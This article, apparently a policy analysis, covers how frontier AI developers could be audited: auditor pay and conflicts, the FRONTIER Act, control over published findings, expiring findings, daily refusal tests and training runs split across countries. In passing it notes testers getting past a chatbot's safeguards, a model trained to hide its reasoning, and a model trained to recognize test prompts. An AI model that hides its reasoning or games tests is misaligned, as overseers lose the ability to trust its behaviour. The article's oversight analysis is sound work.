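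Government pay makes it hard to hire more staff. In its estimate, IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for technical staff, the top of the ordinary US government scale, and says senior researchers would need special terms. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants to attract them for temporary "tours of duty." Dagens PS blames rigid pay scales for slow hiring in Brussels. The EU unit for the most advanced models also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal.

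### Experts who change sides

Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. People also move the other way. Of the 18 people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. A third now works for the California emergency services office, which receives the companies' reports under SB 53.

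Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between the companies and auditing, in either direction. A strict rule would reduce the risk that auditors go easy on a former or future employer, but it would also exclude some of the few people who know where to look. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. It had realized that he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement left after three months. Burns' removal may have had as much to do with the administration's hostility to Anthropic as with his independence, so it is a poor test of cooling-off rules. A published rule with a fixed waiting period would at least treat every company's former employees alike.

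### More money and shorter queues

Britain has spent more, with encouraging results. The Star reported in May that British testers got around the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Transformer notes that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The institute's closer ties to the rest of its government may also explain part of the difference. In October Britain promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

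The United States has mostly discussed doing the same. The administration asked for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million.

Private auditors could pay better, but they would hire from the same small group of experts. The opinion newsletter amuse on X argues that a shortage of licensed assessors could work like a ban, because a small lab might run out of money while waiting for one. It acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act would require only the biggest developers to hire a licensed assessor. The shortage could still delay smaller developers if they needed the same firms for their yearly compliance audits, and a big company could keep an assessor on retainer.

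The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether there are enough assessors. The newsletter calls this "useful and late" and recommends that assessors publish their waiting times. It also recommends letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another, so that they would not have to repeat a year of work when they switch. This would save experts' time, but the new assessor would have to check the old evidence or risk repeating a mistake.

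### Auditors as targets for theft

An assessor that worked for three developers would hold secrets belonging to all three, and might protect them less well than the developers did. Thieves would also want its reports, because they would describe weaknesses that the developers had not yet fixed.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor and the developer would each have to keep every full report and its supporting evidence for at least five years. Reports would be due at least every six months, so an assessor would eventually hold ten or more for each developer. The government would also receive each report, and state attorneys general could sign up for copies.

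A company can reduce the number of copies by keeping its most sensitive material in an on-site reading room open only to part of the audit team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI software could analyze material too sensitive even for the reading room and summarize it for the auditor. The auditor would then have to trust the software, and the tools that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in made errors that people missed for some time.

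Auditors have already tried working on site, including during the Hugging Face investigation.

Reading rooms make it harder to check the auditor's work later. If the evidence can't leave the building, the auditor's file may contain little more than notes, and a supervisor would have to ask the developer for the documents. A developer that wanted to hide something could alter them first. To make such changes detectable, the auditor could keep a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The developer would store the document itself, and a supervisor could later use the fingerprint to check that it was the one the auditor had read.

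### Who decides what the public can read?

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI promised them "editorial independence." But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as October 5, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic seemed to have changed its position in talks with some evaluators.

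Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

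The companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who has worked inside one lab could take its methods to a rival. They have discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and forbidding an evaluator to work inside two labs at once. But staff may be less candid with an observer in the room, and a ban on working at two labs would further limit the already small supply of evaluators.

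The harder problem is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. If a developer's training teaches a model to hide its reasoning, both the public and competitors have good reason to want to know. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The voluntary accord that President Trump and the companies signed in September did not specify how reviews should work.

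The FRONTIER Act offers a partial solution. An assessor's full report would go to the government, so a developer could hide parts of it only from the public. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction in the public version. If federal or state law officers thought a redaction went too far, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. The bill doesn't give the assessor or the public the same right, so a developer could keep an embarrassing passage secret if officials didn't want it published either. Nobody has tried this procedure, and under the voluntary arrangements evaluators still have to negotiate with each company.

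### Findings that expire

Suppose an auditor concludes that a model is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon because a filter blocks dangerous answers. If an engineer loosens the filter the next week, that conclusion no longer holds, but the report will look just as authoritative.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, and treat the finding as expired when any of them changes. In this example, the audit report might name the model version, the filter's settings and the tools the model could use. A reader could then tell whether the finding still applied, provided the company disclosed any changes.

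Audits would also check some parts of a company more often than others. Management and safety culture change slowly, so an occasional thorough review may be enough. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously check what changes fastest, such as the model's answers and the settings in use.

For a continuous check, the auditor's software could send the live model 1,000 dangerous requests every day. If the model normally refuses 99% of them, about ten will get through on an average day, and random variation will usually leave the count between four and sixteen. If 30 got through one day, the auditor would ask what had changed since the day before. The auditor would need to vary the requests so the company couldn't train its model to recognize them. The check would also miss changes to models the company used only internally, unless the software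 could access those too.

Under the FRONTIER Act, certain events trigger a review. An assessor has seven days to report that an earlier finding no longer holds, and the developer then has 21 days to send the government a full response, including the assessor's opinion of it. The process could therefore take four weeks, and the developer might change the model again in that time. The government could also order a new assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

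But the seven days start only when the assessor reaches its conclusion, not when the developer makes the change. The bill gives the assessor access on request but doesn't plainly require the developer to tell the assessor about every change that could undermine a finding. Pathogen laboratories must get approval before making such changes. Waiting for approval would be too slow for routine AI updates, but a developer could automatically notify its assessor whenever it altered a safeguard named in the report.

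Some of this is already in use. The British institute and CAISI test some new models around the time of release, and an incident triggered the Hugging Face investigation, though that review took place by invitation. Continuous checks are less developed. Brundage and colleagues present them as part of a mature auditing system that does not yet exist.

### Rented computers in several countries

A developer may have researchers in two countries and train its models in data centers it rents in three others. An inspector at one of these data centers can count the chips, see how they are connected, and check from the power supply whether they are in use. She can also secure the machines before anyone erases them.

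An inspector cannot tell from the hardware who decided to start a job, what the finished model can do, or whether chips elsewhere did the rest of the work. The owner of the building that houses it may not know either. A cloud company's billing records cover only work run on its own machines. An inspector could often learn more at the developer's headquarters, where staff can open logs from every site, if she had the legal right to see them.

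A developer could also split a training run to keep each part below a reporting limit, much as money launderers split large deposits. According to one analysis cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an openly available language model, as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each.

Training a model across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods need much less communication. In one project, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Startups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents. These models are much smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the methods can scale to the largest training runs.

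One proposed remedy is to make cloud companies verify who their customers are, as banks do. The companies would add up each customer's chip time and give a warning when it approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. This would detect a training run split among several companies only if they pooled their records. The US executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 included identity checks for foreign cloud customers and reports on large computing clusters. Nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a customer was trying to hide something.

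A developer might also move its work to a country with weaker rules. Moving entirely would be expensive because the developer would need chips, electricity and staff there, and it could still have to undergo audits if it sold to Americans. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that operate in US interstate or foreign commerce, and the EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies. These rules would constrain a developer less if it had no product to sell and kept its models for its own use.

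A company could much more easily send a single experiment to a foreign data center while its staff stayed where they were. An audit should therefore account for all of the company's computing, wherever the chips are. The text of the FRONTIER Act would allow this, because it gives assessors access to the records and systems they reasonably need without limiting them to the United States. But another country could refuse to let the auditor in or forbid the company to hand over data.

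Governments could agree to let one another's inspectors in, or create a shared body to carry out inspections. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway are leading an effort that 20 other countries have signed on to, which would create an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports it, but the US government opposes international regulation of AI. Without such an agreement, an auditor will need permission to inspect a foreign data center from both the company that runs it and the country that hosts it.
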